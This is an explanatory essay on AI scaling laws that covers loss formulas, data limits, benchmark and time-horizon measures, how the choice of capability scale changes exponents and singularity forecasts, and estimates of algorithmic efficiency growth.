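Developers often depart from the best split on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget, but that a smaller model is cheaper to run. Some developers train on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, the resulting model is a tenth of the size of the best one for the same compute, but its excess loss is about 35% higher. The best split would reach that loss with a fifth of the compute. The true penalty may be larger, since *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models trained on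 extreme amounts of text keep improving, but more slowly than the formula predicts.

### When data stop growing

The exponent s applies when data grow along with compute. If compute quadruples every year, the best split between model size and data requires about twice as many tokens every year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the stock of web text grows by only 3% a year.

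If D stops at some value D₀, the loss formula becomes

L = (L∞ + b/D₀^n) + a/N^m

When new data runs out, the data term becomes part of the loss floor. At the best split of compute between model size and data, this term makes up m/(m+n) of the excess loss, or about half for text. A developer who runs out of new data at that point can remove only the other half, even with a model of unlimited size.

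The slowdown is small at first. Under the corrected formula, the first tenfold increase in compute removes 28% of the excess loss if data is fixed, compared with 34% if data keeps growing. After a thousandfold increase, the figures are 47% and 71%. An exponent measured while data was plentiful would predict the effect of the first tenfold increase fairly well but greatly overestimate later gains.

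Developers can also train on the same text more than once. The formula does not cover this because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs in which nearly every token was new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore separates the number of unique tokens from the number of passes over them. It also describes a 2023 approach that replaces the token count with an effective count, which levels off as repetition increases.

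Kim and colleagues found that repeating data can eventually raise the loss, not just stop lowering it. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on compute. For a model with 300 million parameters, more passes over the text first lowered the loss and then raised it, because the model began to memorise its training data. Larger models had the same problem. Even with the number of passes tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

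The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a pull towards zero on every parameter that discourages memorising. The best settings were up to about 30 times the usual strength. Loss then fell steadily with model size, and with N in billions of parameters it followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

An exponent of 1.02 is three times the usual one for text, and Kim and colleagues interpret it as a sign that bigger models help more when training makes better use of the data. But the loss is also falling toward a much higher floor. At 1.4 billion parameters, the formula puts the loss within 0.04 of that floor, so making the model larger would barely reduce it further.

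Ensembles got below this floor. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models that start from different random settings and see the data in different orders. With 300-million-parameter members, the floor fell to 3.34, and tuning the members for use in a group lowered it to 3.27. Three such models together beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. When both the size and the number of members grew without limit, the standard method would have needed 5.17 times as much data to match the resulting loss.

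Kim and colleagues expect this advantage to persist with larger datasets. If it carried over to the corrected Chinchilla formula, it would cut the data term by about 45%. This substantial gain would come only once, because multiplying D by a constant leaves the exponent n unchanged. Another 45% cut would need a further improvement of the same size or five times the data. Such methods postpone the data floor, for a time that depends on how fast the supply of new data grows.

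### Reinforcement learning and compute at answering time

The loss laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results, and they let models use more compute on each answer. OpenAI notes that long reasoning improves a model without changing its loss, so L does not measure these gains.

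The best-known evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model in September 2024. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose in a roughly straight line with both the compute used in training and the compute used in answering. Forethought points out that the compute axes were logarithmic. The compute required therefore grew exponentially, by the same factor for each equal gain in accuracy.

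This is a weaker relation than a power law, and it has no counterpart to s. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the straight line must be the middle of a curve that flattens. Its slope also depends on the test, because accuracy rises over a wider range of compute when the problems vary more in difficulty.

Ensembles lower the loss itself by using more compute at answering time. Running K models takes K times as much compute per answer, and Kim and colleagues found that the loss above the ensemble's floor falls roughly as 1/K. Doubling the compute per answer therefore roughly halves that remaining loss, a far larger reduction than doubling pretraining compute gives, though the floor limits the total gain. Kim and colleagues also trained a single model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the compute per answer. Some of the gain from answering-time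 compute can therefore come from training instead.

### Why the exponents are small

The data-dimension theory treats learning as filling in a smooth function between known points. In d dimensions, the spacing between D evenly spread points is proportional to D^(−1/d), because halving the spacing takes 2^d times as many points. If the excess loss falls with the square of the spacing, the exponent n equals 2/d, and a value of 0.35 would mean that text varies in about six independent ways that matter for prediction. If the function were smoother, loss could fall faster as the spacing shrinks, so the same exponent could correspond to more dimensions. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan connected error to a dataset's dimension in 2020.

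In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a rival theory in which a model learns many separate skills of very unequal frequency. Suppose the kth most common skill occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+v)). A model that has learned the K most common skills still incurs extra loss on all the rarer ones, whose combined frequency falls as K^(−v). If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, K grows in proportion to N and the size exponent is m = v. If a model needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, K grows only as D^(1/(1+v)), so the data exponent is n = v/(1+v).

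The two theories predict different relations between the size exponent m and the data exponent n, so the fits can test them. In the skills theory, n is always below m. Hoffmann and colleagues originally found m = 0.34, which implies n = 0.25, close to their fitted value of 0.28. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues agrees less well, because its m = 0.348 implies n = 0.26 and they found 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02. The dimension theory fits the corrected exponents better. It predicts that m and n are equal if a model with N parameters divides the same space into about N regions, and for text they are nearly equal. But neither theory in this simple form matches the single-cell data, where m = 0.81. The skills theory would predict n = 0.45 there, and the dimension theory would predict n = 0.81.

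The skills theory has better support as an account of how learning proceeds. Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Models typically learned to predict a given token in one fairly sudden step. These steps came at widely different times, and adding them together reproduced the smooth fall in total loss. Changing the mix of training text according to when its tokens became learnable made the loss fall 11% faster. Because Wang measured those times from the training runs, the result explains the shape of the curve but does not predict its exponent in advance.

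Cagnetta and colleagues do make such a prediction, for the data exponent alone. Their argument starts from how far back in a text a model can usefully look:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance k between them, roughly as k^(−h).
2. A sample of D tokens measures any correlation with random error of about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2h)).
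3. Knowing the previous k tokens leaves an uncertainty about the next one that exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to k^(−g).
4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within the detectable distance, the excess loss falls as D^(−g/(2h)), and n = g/(2h).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, they measured g = 0.325 and h = 0.88, which gives a predicted n of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted n was 0.141. Small models they trained on each collection improved at about the predicted rates, without any constants adjusted to fit. At these exponents, halving the data term takes about 42 times as much text for the stories and about 137 times for Wikipedia, compared with about 7 times under the corrected Chinchilla fit.

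The test covered correlations over a few tens of tokens, while current models can read more than 100,000 at once and learn from trillions. It is not yet known whether the argument holds at that scale. If it does, the exponent n is mainly a property of the text, and a better network design of the same broad type would improve the constant b but not change n. Algorithmic progress would then reduce the resources needed to reach each level of loss, but returns would diminish just as quickly. Cagnetta and colleagues allow for exceptions, because one kind of network learned faster than the argument allows on artificial data with a simple hierarchical structure.

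Learning theory gives a more general limit. Hoffmann and colleagues note in an appendix that training corrects a model using noisy samples, and that with such methods the data term generally shrinks no faster than D^(−1/2). This is for much the same reason that an opinion poll must quadruple its sample to halve its random error. The limit caps n at 0.5. For simple two-layer networks, theory also suggests a size exponent of about 0.5. If language models reached both values, s would be 0.25, and halving the excess loss would take 16 times the compute. Even with an arbitrarily large m, s would stay below 0.5, and halving the excess loss would take more than 4 times the compute.

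The cap depends on assumptions about the problem. When the loss curves upward in every direction from its minimum, the same methods can reach 1/D. The single-cell exponent of 0.57 is already slightly above the supposed limit, although it comes from a fit to only 22 training runs. The bound also assumes that the training examples are not specially selected. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed, in theory and in experiments, that carefully selecting examples can make error fall faster than any power law.

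## How the choice of capability measure changes the exponent

Researchers score models by their loss, their benchmark results, indices that combine many benchmarks, or the length of task they can complete. These measures change at very different rates as compute increases, so an exponent for "capability" means little unless we know which measure it uses.

### Diminishing returns in loss

Forethought builds a pessimistic argument on the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues found. It defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Accuracy grows as compute to the power 0.050, or 1/20, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The corresponding powers are about 11 for data and 13 for model size. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its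 size, but in practice those powers rarely exceed 3.

The arithmetic is right, but the figure of 20 depends partly on how accuracy is defined. Defining it as one divided by the loss counts the unpredictability of text as model error. If accuracy is instead one divided by the excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor set by that unpredictability, the corrected Chinchilla fit gives an exponent of 0.18, and compute grows only as the 5.6th power of accuracy. Because the floor is 1.82, accuracy cannot exceed 0.55 under the first definition, but it has no upper limit under the second. Forethought also concedes that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures. Revenue, for example, might rise more than proportionally with the resources spent.

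### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(I − d)))

Here I is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and w sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The values of I, d and w come from a fit to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

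The zero and unit of the capability scale are conventions, because the predicted scores stay the same if we add the same constant to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every w. The paper puts zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and sets that benchmark's w to one. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

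Within a family of models that share algorithms and data, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

I = κ · ln C + constant

The average κ for three families of Meta's Llama models is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Capability therefore grows with the logarithm of compute rather than as a power law. Its elasticity with respect to compute is κ/I, which falls from 0.105 at GPT-4's level to 0.063 at GPT-5's, and moving the zero point of the capability scale would change both figures. The exponential of capability, e^I, does follow a power law in compute, with exponent κ, but the size of κ depends on the unit of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the published index and get an exponent of about 6.5. Most of the difference between 6.5 and 0.168 comes from the published index's much smaller units.

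For a single benchmark, the two formulas together imply that the odds of success, score/(1 − score), grow as compute to the power wκ. The elasticity of the score with respect to compute is wκ · (1 − score), which is nine times as large at a score of 10% as at 90%. The score therefore shows diminishing returns near its maximum, even if each doubling of compute still adds the same amount to the index.

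The *FAQ* from Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, though other things people care about need not be linear in the index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* is more sceptical and compares the index to IQ, whose intervals also come from modelling assumptions. When w is one, equal steps in capability raise a score from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. Another S-shaped curve could rank the models in the same order but space them differently.

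### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit: the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculates horizons from 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it uses an expert's estimate instead. For each model, METR then fits a straight line relating the log-odds of success to the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the line gives a 50% chance of success.

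*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how the horizon responds to training compute when algorithms stay fixed. Across the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the horizon roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 0.454, after adjusting for models with a poor balance between model size and training data, though the curve flattens somewhat at the top. The Rosetta Stone paper provides an indirect check. It finds that the horizon in minutes is about e^(3.69 · I − 4.58), which makes the compute exponent 3.69κ. This is 0.62 for the average κ and 0.44 for Llama 3.1, whose κ is only 0.12.

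The Llama 3.1 family shows how much the choice of scale matters. Its models were all trained on the same text, so the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, used about 51 times as much training compute as the smallest, with 8 billion. The table shows this increase on five scales, using the corrected Chinchilla formula for the loss and a κ of 0.12 for the rest.

| Measure | Effect of 51 times the compute | Elasticity |
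|---|---|---|
| One divided by the loss | 7% higher | 0.017 |
| Capability on the original scale | 0.47 higher | Falls as capability rises |
| Exponential of that capability | 1.6 times | 0.12 |
| Time horizon | 5.7 times | 0.44 |
| Exponential of the published index | About 280,000 times | 3.2 |

The last row is approximate. It relies on Epoch AI's observation that, when the index launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. One unit on the original scale is then about 27 points.

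Equal ratios can represent unequal progress even when capability is measured in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally difficult for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An exponent measured while models pass through the 2-to-30-minute range would be too high for longer horizons. The ability scores from Nguyen and Fithian's model, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons more closely than their corrected horizons do, so METR's chart may work better as an index of ability than as a measure of time.

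The highest horizons are also the least certain. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the expanded task set as nearly saturated. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Such an uneven correction changes the slope of the curve as well as its height.

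### Small errors and long tasks

The best-known reply to the diminishing-returns argument uses task length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step of a task right with probability x, where one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing H steps is x^H. Setting this to one half gives

H = ln(0.5) / ln(x) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − x)

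At 99% accuracy per step, the model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that task length, H, rises to about 693 steps. A benchmark made of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, even though H has grown tenfold. Each doubling of H requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. Starting from H = 1, five doublings take accuracy from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%.

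Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half the tasks. Larger models kept an accurate total for considerably more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink as models grew. The study had at most four model sizes per family and did not fit a scaling law.

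The experiments also contradicted the assumption of constant accuracy. Models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, and increasing model size did not fix this. Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem. In a version that packed many additions into one turn and required 80% accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. Real tasks contain harder steps than these additions, but they often let a model notice and correct an error.

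Compounding does not by itself remove diminishing returns to compute. Task length H is inversely proportional to the error rate, so their exponents are the same size with opposite signs. If errors per step fell as slowly as excess loss, with an exponent of 0.18, doubling the task length would take 49 times the compute. At the measured exponent of 0.454, it takes about 4.6 times. In this simple model, the larger exponent means that errors on the steps of these tasks fall faster than excess loss. The reply is strongest against benchmark accuracy, which has to level off near 100% even if models can complete much longer tasks.

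Measuring capability by task length can also make ordinary progress look like a singularity. Suppose the error rate per step starts at 1% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a year. H is 69 steps at first, 138 after five years, 693 after nine and infinite after ten. It follows dH/dt ∝ H², which has an exponent of 2, even though accuracy improves by the same amount every year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that artificial general intelligence will have an "infinite" time horizon. Such a system could complete tasks of any length, but its abilities would still have limits.

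### The same growth on two scales

Genewein and colleagues consider how capability would grow if effective compute kept growing exponentially. Capability would grow linearly if each equal step requires multiplying effective compute by a fixed factor, and exponentially if capability is proportional to effective compute. They consider a definitive answer impossible and allow for linear growth, exponential growth "or anything in-between", before counting any boost from AI improving itself.

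Part of the disagreement is about which scale to use for measuring capability. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and κ is 0.168, capability on the Rosetta Stone scale rises by 0.39 a year, which is linear growth. The same models' time horizon multiplies by about 4.2 each year, which is exponential growth. Which description matters more depends on the quantity one wants to predict, such as revenue or the speed of research, and on how it responds to each measure.

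A change of scale can also move an exponent from one side of the threshold to the other. Take a system with

dI/dt = I^0.5

Its total feedback exponent is 0.5, so there is no singularity. Starting from 1, capability follows I = (1 + t/2)². Now let a second analyst use J = e^I as the measure of capability. By the chain rule, dJ/dt = e^I · dI/dt, and since I = ln J,

dJ/dt = J · (ln J)^0.5

The elasticity of this rate with respect to J is 1 + 1/(2 ln J), which exceeds one at every J above 1.

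| Year | I | J | Elasticity on the I scale | Elasticity on the J scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 9 | 8,100 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 16 | 8.9 million | 0.5 | 1.03 |

J is still finite at every date, because it is the exponential of a finite number. Osgood's test gives the same result, since the integral of 1/[J · (ln J)^0.5] grows without limit.

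Suppose the second analyst has only the first two years of data. J has risen 20-fold and its growth rate has doubled, so a power law through the two endpoints has an exponent of about 1.23. The blow-up formula then predicts that J becomes infinite after 4.3 years, when its true value is about 22,000. The analyst measured the average elasticity correctly but wrongly assumed that it stays constant.

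Moving the scale's zero point can have a similar effect. If J = I + 3, the same system has an elasticity of 2 when I is 1, falling towards 0.5 as I grows. A change of scale can also hide a singularity. The equation dI/dt = I² reaches infinity in finite time, but on the scale J = ln I its elasticity equals J, which is below one until I passes 2.7. An exponent measured over a limited range of an arbitrary scale therefore can't establish whether there will be a singularity, whether it is above or below one.

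### Quantities that survive a change of scale

A singularity in I is also a singularity in J, at the same date, if finite values of I correspond to finite values of J and infinite I corresponds to infinite J. I and e^I meet this condition, but accuracy per step and task length do not, because 100% accuracy is a finite value that corresponds to an infinite task length.

Raising a capability measure to a positive power keeps the exponent on the same side of one. If J = I^c, an exponent of p for I becomes 1 + (p − 1)/c for J. With c = 2, for example, 1.2 becomes 1.1. The initial growth rate also doubles, so the predicted date of the blow-up stays the same. The main AI measures are not related by a power, because the time horizon grows roughly exponentially with the capability index.

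In the marginal gain relation, the exponents α, β and γ do not depend on how one scores capability. They compare rates of improvement at a fixed level of capability, and changing the scale multiplies all of those rates by the same factor. Changing the scale does alter the direct effect of capability, q, and the input responses u, v and ξ. Adding exponents from studies that use different scales therefore gives a number with no clear meaning.

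Algorithmic efficiency, A, is a less arbitrary measure than capability. It is a ratio between amounts of compute, and giving a level of performance a different score does not change how many operations a developer needs to reach it. The relationship between A and the speed of algorithmic progress, dA/dt, therefore does not depend on the choice of capability scale. Capability is still an intermediate step in the feedback loop, but its scale cancels out when dA/dt is written in terms of A.

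In the earlier case, capability I is proportional to A^0.5 and research speed to I², so the product of the two elasticities is 1. If we replace I with J = I³, then J is proportional to A^1.5 and research speed to J^(2/3), and the product is still 1. Any smooth, rising change of scale multiplies the first elasticity by the elasticity of J with respect to I and divides the second by the same amount. As Cunningham and colleagues note, the size of each elasticity depends on how one scores capability, but their product does not. Doubling the size of the index's units would cut their 6.5 to 3.25 and double the measured response of research to capability.

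This covers acceleration in efficiency. To determine whether capability itself accelerates in percentage terms, Cunningham and colleagues add a term for how the elasticity of capability with respect to A changes as A rises. They expect this term to be near zero when capability is measured as the exponential of the index, because the index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. When capability is measured by the raw index, the term is negative, because the elasticity κ/I falls as capability grows. Two analysts could therefore agree that algorithmic progress is accelerating but disagree about whether capability is, only because they measure capability differently.

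The choice of scale cancels out only if both links use the same scale. Combining Cunningham and colleagues' 6.5 with Epoch AI's five points per doubling implies that the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.9. Whitfill and colleagues measured an exponent about half that size. An analyst who took the first link from the index, converted it to time horizons and then used research speed measured against the time horizon could easily get a loop twice as strong as the direct estimate gives.

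The cancellation also requires that better algorithms raise the same measure of capability that determines the speed of research. The Rosetta Stone paper found that several Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. Two models with the same index could therefore differ in how much they help AI researchers. Research speed would then have no single elasticity with respect to capability, and changing the index's scale would not fix that.

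## Algorithmic efficiency and its dependence on scale

Algorithmic efficiency (A) does not depend on how one scores capability, but researchers cannot measure it directly from a training run. They fit a scaling law, calculate how much models should have improved from extra compute alone, and count any further improvement as efficiency. This remainder includes gains from cleaner training text, better-chosen model sizes and new network designs, along with any errors in the scaling law.

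A new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 if it matches an old one's performance with a fifth of the compute.

Suppose that leading developers quadruple their training compute in a year and that the excess loss falls by 40%. With the compute exponent s at 0.18, the extra compute explains a fall of only 22%. Under the old methods, the full 40% would have taken

(1/0.6)^(1/0.18) ≈ 17

times as much compute. The developers used 4 times as much, so new methods supplied the remaining factor of about 4.3. This figure is very sensitive to the exponent. With s at 0.15, the value from the original Chinchilla fit, the old methods would have needed 30 times the compute, and A would have grown 7.5-fold. The less compute helps, the more of the same improvement counts as algorithmic.

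### Estimates from three to ten times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* fits one scaling law to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. The law multiplies each model's size and data by factors that grow exponentially with the model's publication date. Because compute is proportional to size times data, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of A. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), so A grew about 2.7-fold a year.

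Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress from time horizons. METR's horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. If the horizon grows as effective compute to the power 0.454, effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, so algorithms account for the remaining factor of 3.5. This estimate includes some gains from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. However, the exponent comes from only two model families.

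*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same subtraction to its capability scale. Among the most capable models at each date, capability rose by 0.297 a year beyond the increase explained by compute. Each one-unit increase in ln C adds 0.168 to capability, so A grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, a year.

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 loss study and the Rosetta Stone paper, gives a higher figure in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold a year. This is a judgement based on the whole literature, and Ho jokes that it might change from day to day.

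| Source | What it measures | Growth of A per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on fixed texts | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho | Judgement, all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The lowest and highest figures may not conflict, since they cover different things. Anthropic once informally estimated, without giving its reasoning, that post-training alone improves efficiency threefold a year. Multiplying that by roughly threefold for pretraining gives about ninefold a year.

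Much of the remaining spread comes from the exponent, as in the worked example. The Rosetta Stone paper gets fourfold growth if it estimates the effect of compute from the Llama 2 models and 20-fold growth if it uses Llama 3.1, where compute appears to help less. Following the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, also raises the central estimate from 6 to 9.

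Statistical fits also tend to assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Ho concedes that this is clearly false and cites Parker Whitfill as saying that correcting it could make growth up to nine times slower than the 2024 paper estimated. Simpler approaches, which track the model that reaches a given level of performance with the least training compute, rely on very few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve by an absurd factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

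Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, also makes efficiency gains look larger than they are. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, the language model BERT, for 3% of the training compute, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Developers could not use distillation in this way to surpass their best existing model.

The disagreement matters for forecasts of runaway progress because, in Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether self-sustaining acceleration occurs. It occurs in 85% of runs in the top fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

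### Gains that grow with compute

If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, a 2025 model would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the designs of GPT-2 and recent models look. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the unexplained gains by changing one component of a small language model at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed loss.

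Their oldest baseline was an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. Within the transformer, they tested later changes to activation functions, which shape each unit's output, and to positional encodings, which mark the order of tokens. They also tested normalisation, which keeps numbers inside the network in a workable range, as well as optimisers, which adjust the parameters, and learning-rate schedules.

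Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain, and learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. At a loss that transformers reach with about 10^15 operations, all the tested improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. This raised the total to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 loss study extrapolated for roughly the same period.

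The gap between LSTMs and transformers shrank when both were trained at several sizes. To reach an excess loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. At 2017 compute levels, the ratio was about 77.

A difference in exponents produces this pattern. If the excess loss falls as C^(−s₁) under the old method and C^(−s₂) under the new one, the gain grows as

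C^(1 − s₁/s₂)

where C is the compute that the old method uses. With equal exponents, the gain is the same at every scale. If s₁ is three quarters of s₂, the gain grows as C^0.25, so using 10,000 times the compute makes it ten times as large.

| Change | Gain in small experiments | Extrapolated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Components changed after 2017 | Mostly below 2× each | About the same |
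| LSTM to transformer | 7.9×, with the changes above | 352× |
| Kaplan's split of compute to Chinchilla's | About 1× | 3.7× |
| All changes counted | Below 100× | 3,360× |

Switching to Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and training data gains more at large scale because Kaplan's recommended split was furthest from optimal for large models. This switch and the move to transformers account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain, measured on a log scale. The total gain averages about 2.1-fold a year and is smaller than the 2024 estimate of the total by a factor of 6.5.

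The large-scale figures are much less certain than the small-scale ones. Ho notes that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the result for 2023 extends a fitted line by about five orders of magnitude. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The two changes still account for most of the logarithmic gain if the difference in exponents is 25% larger or smaller.

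The 2024 loss study estimated that switching to the transformer lowered loss only as much as using 7.2 times the compute would, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. It assumed that transformers lower loss by the same proportion at every scale, so part of any gain that grows with compute could appear in its results as steady progress over time.

Scale dependence also undermines the idea that A is a single number, because its measured growth depends on the baseline algorithm. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with exponentially more compute, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The developer's algorithm hasn't changed, and the growth relative to the LSTM occurs because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases.

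### An extreme case with fixed compute

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separate the question that matters most, whether algorithmic progress could produce a rapid takeoff with total compute held constant, from more tractable questions about the past. A deliberately extreme model shows how far apart the answers could be:

I = min(A, C) · C

The units of A and C are chosen to make them comparable. While A is below C, capability equals A · C, the usual definition of effective compute, and a 1% rise in A raises capability by 1%. Once A reaches C, capability equals C², so raising A further has no effect, and a 1% rise in C raises capability by about 2%.

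| Case | A | C | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both inputs grow | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Then only efficiency grows | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Only compute grows from the start | 1 | 100 | 100 |

From the first two rows alone, algorithms can reasonably be credited with half of the logarithmic gain, since capability would have reached only 100 without them. But algorithms could not continue to raise capability alone. With compute fixed at 100, capability can never exceed 10,000, however fast AI systems discover new methods. At that limit, any feedback loop that runs from efficiency through capability to research has a strength of zero.

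Real innovations are less extreme. A new design with a better exponent would immediately deliver a large gain at today's compute. Holding compute fixed would stop only the further growth of gains from designs already in use, such as the 63% a year in the example above. The effect of fixed compute on future progress therefore depends on how much of the measured growth in A came from new ideas and how much from running old ideas on more compute.

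One reply to the pessimistic reading is that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. A developer who expects four times the compute next year has more reason to look for methods that will work at that size than to perfect methods that help only at the current one. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for other kinds of methods. Patel and Han (2026) argue similarly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that the main contribution of much recent research was to make larger training runs possible, for example by preventing numerical breakdowns and memory shortages.

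Ho thinks that methods with large gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, or someone would have found them already. The reply weakens that inference for the leading companies, but less so for researchers with small budgets, who always had a reason to look for such methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms at 10^16 operations improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give. But small groups have far fewer people and run far fewer experiments than the big developers, so their record is only weak evidence about what a large research effort could find.

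### Better data counted as better algorithms

AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Millidge thinks few recent algorithmic changes have had a massive impact. The main ones are reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. Both depend heavily on the data developers use.

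Patel and Han tested a version of this claim. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training method and a public text dataset. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 dataset was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 method to the 2025 method was equivalent to using 3.7 times.

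Upgrading both multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, which overstates the combined effect, as it did in the LSTM experiments.

The measured efficiency gain from better data probably depends on the performance measure. Text filtered to resemble exam questions and their explanations may help a lot on multiple-choice tests but little with predicting old Wikipedia articles. Efficiency estimates based on loss may therefore include less of the progress from better data than estimates based on benchmarks. In the literature that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed, most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although a tenfold gain was claimed for one newer dataset.

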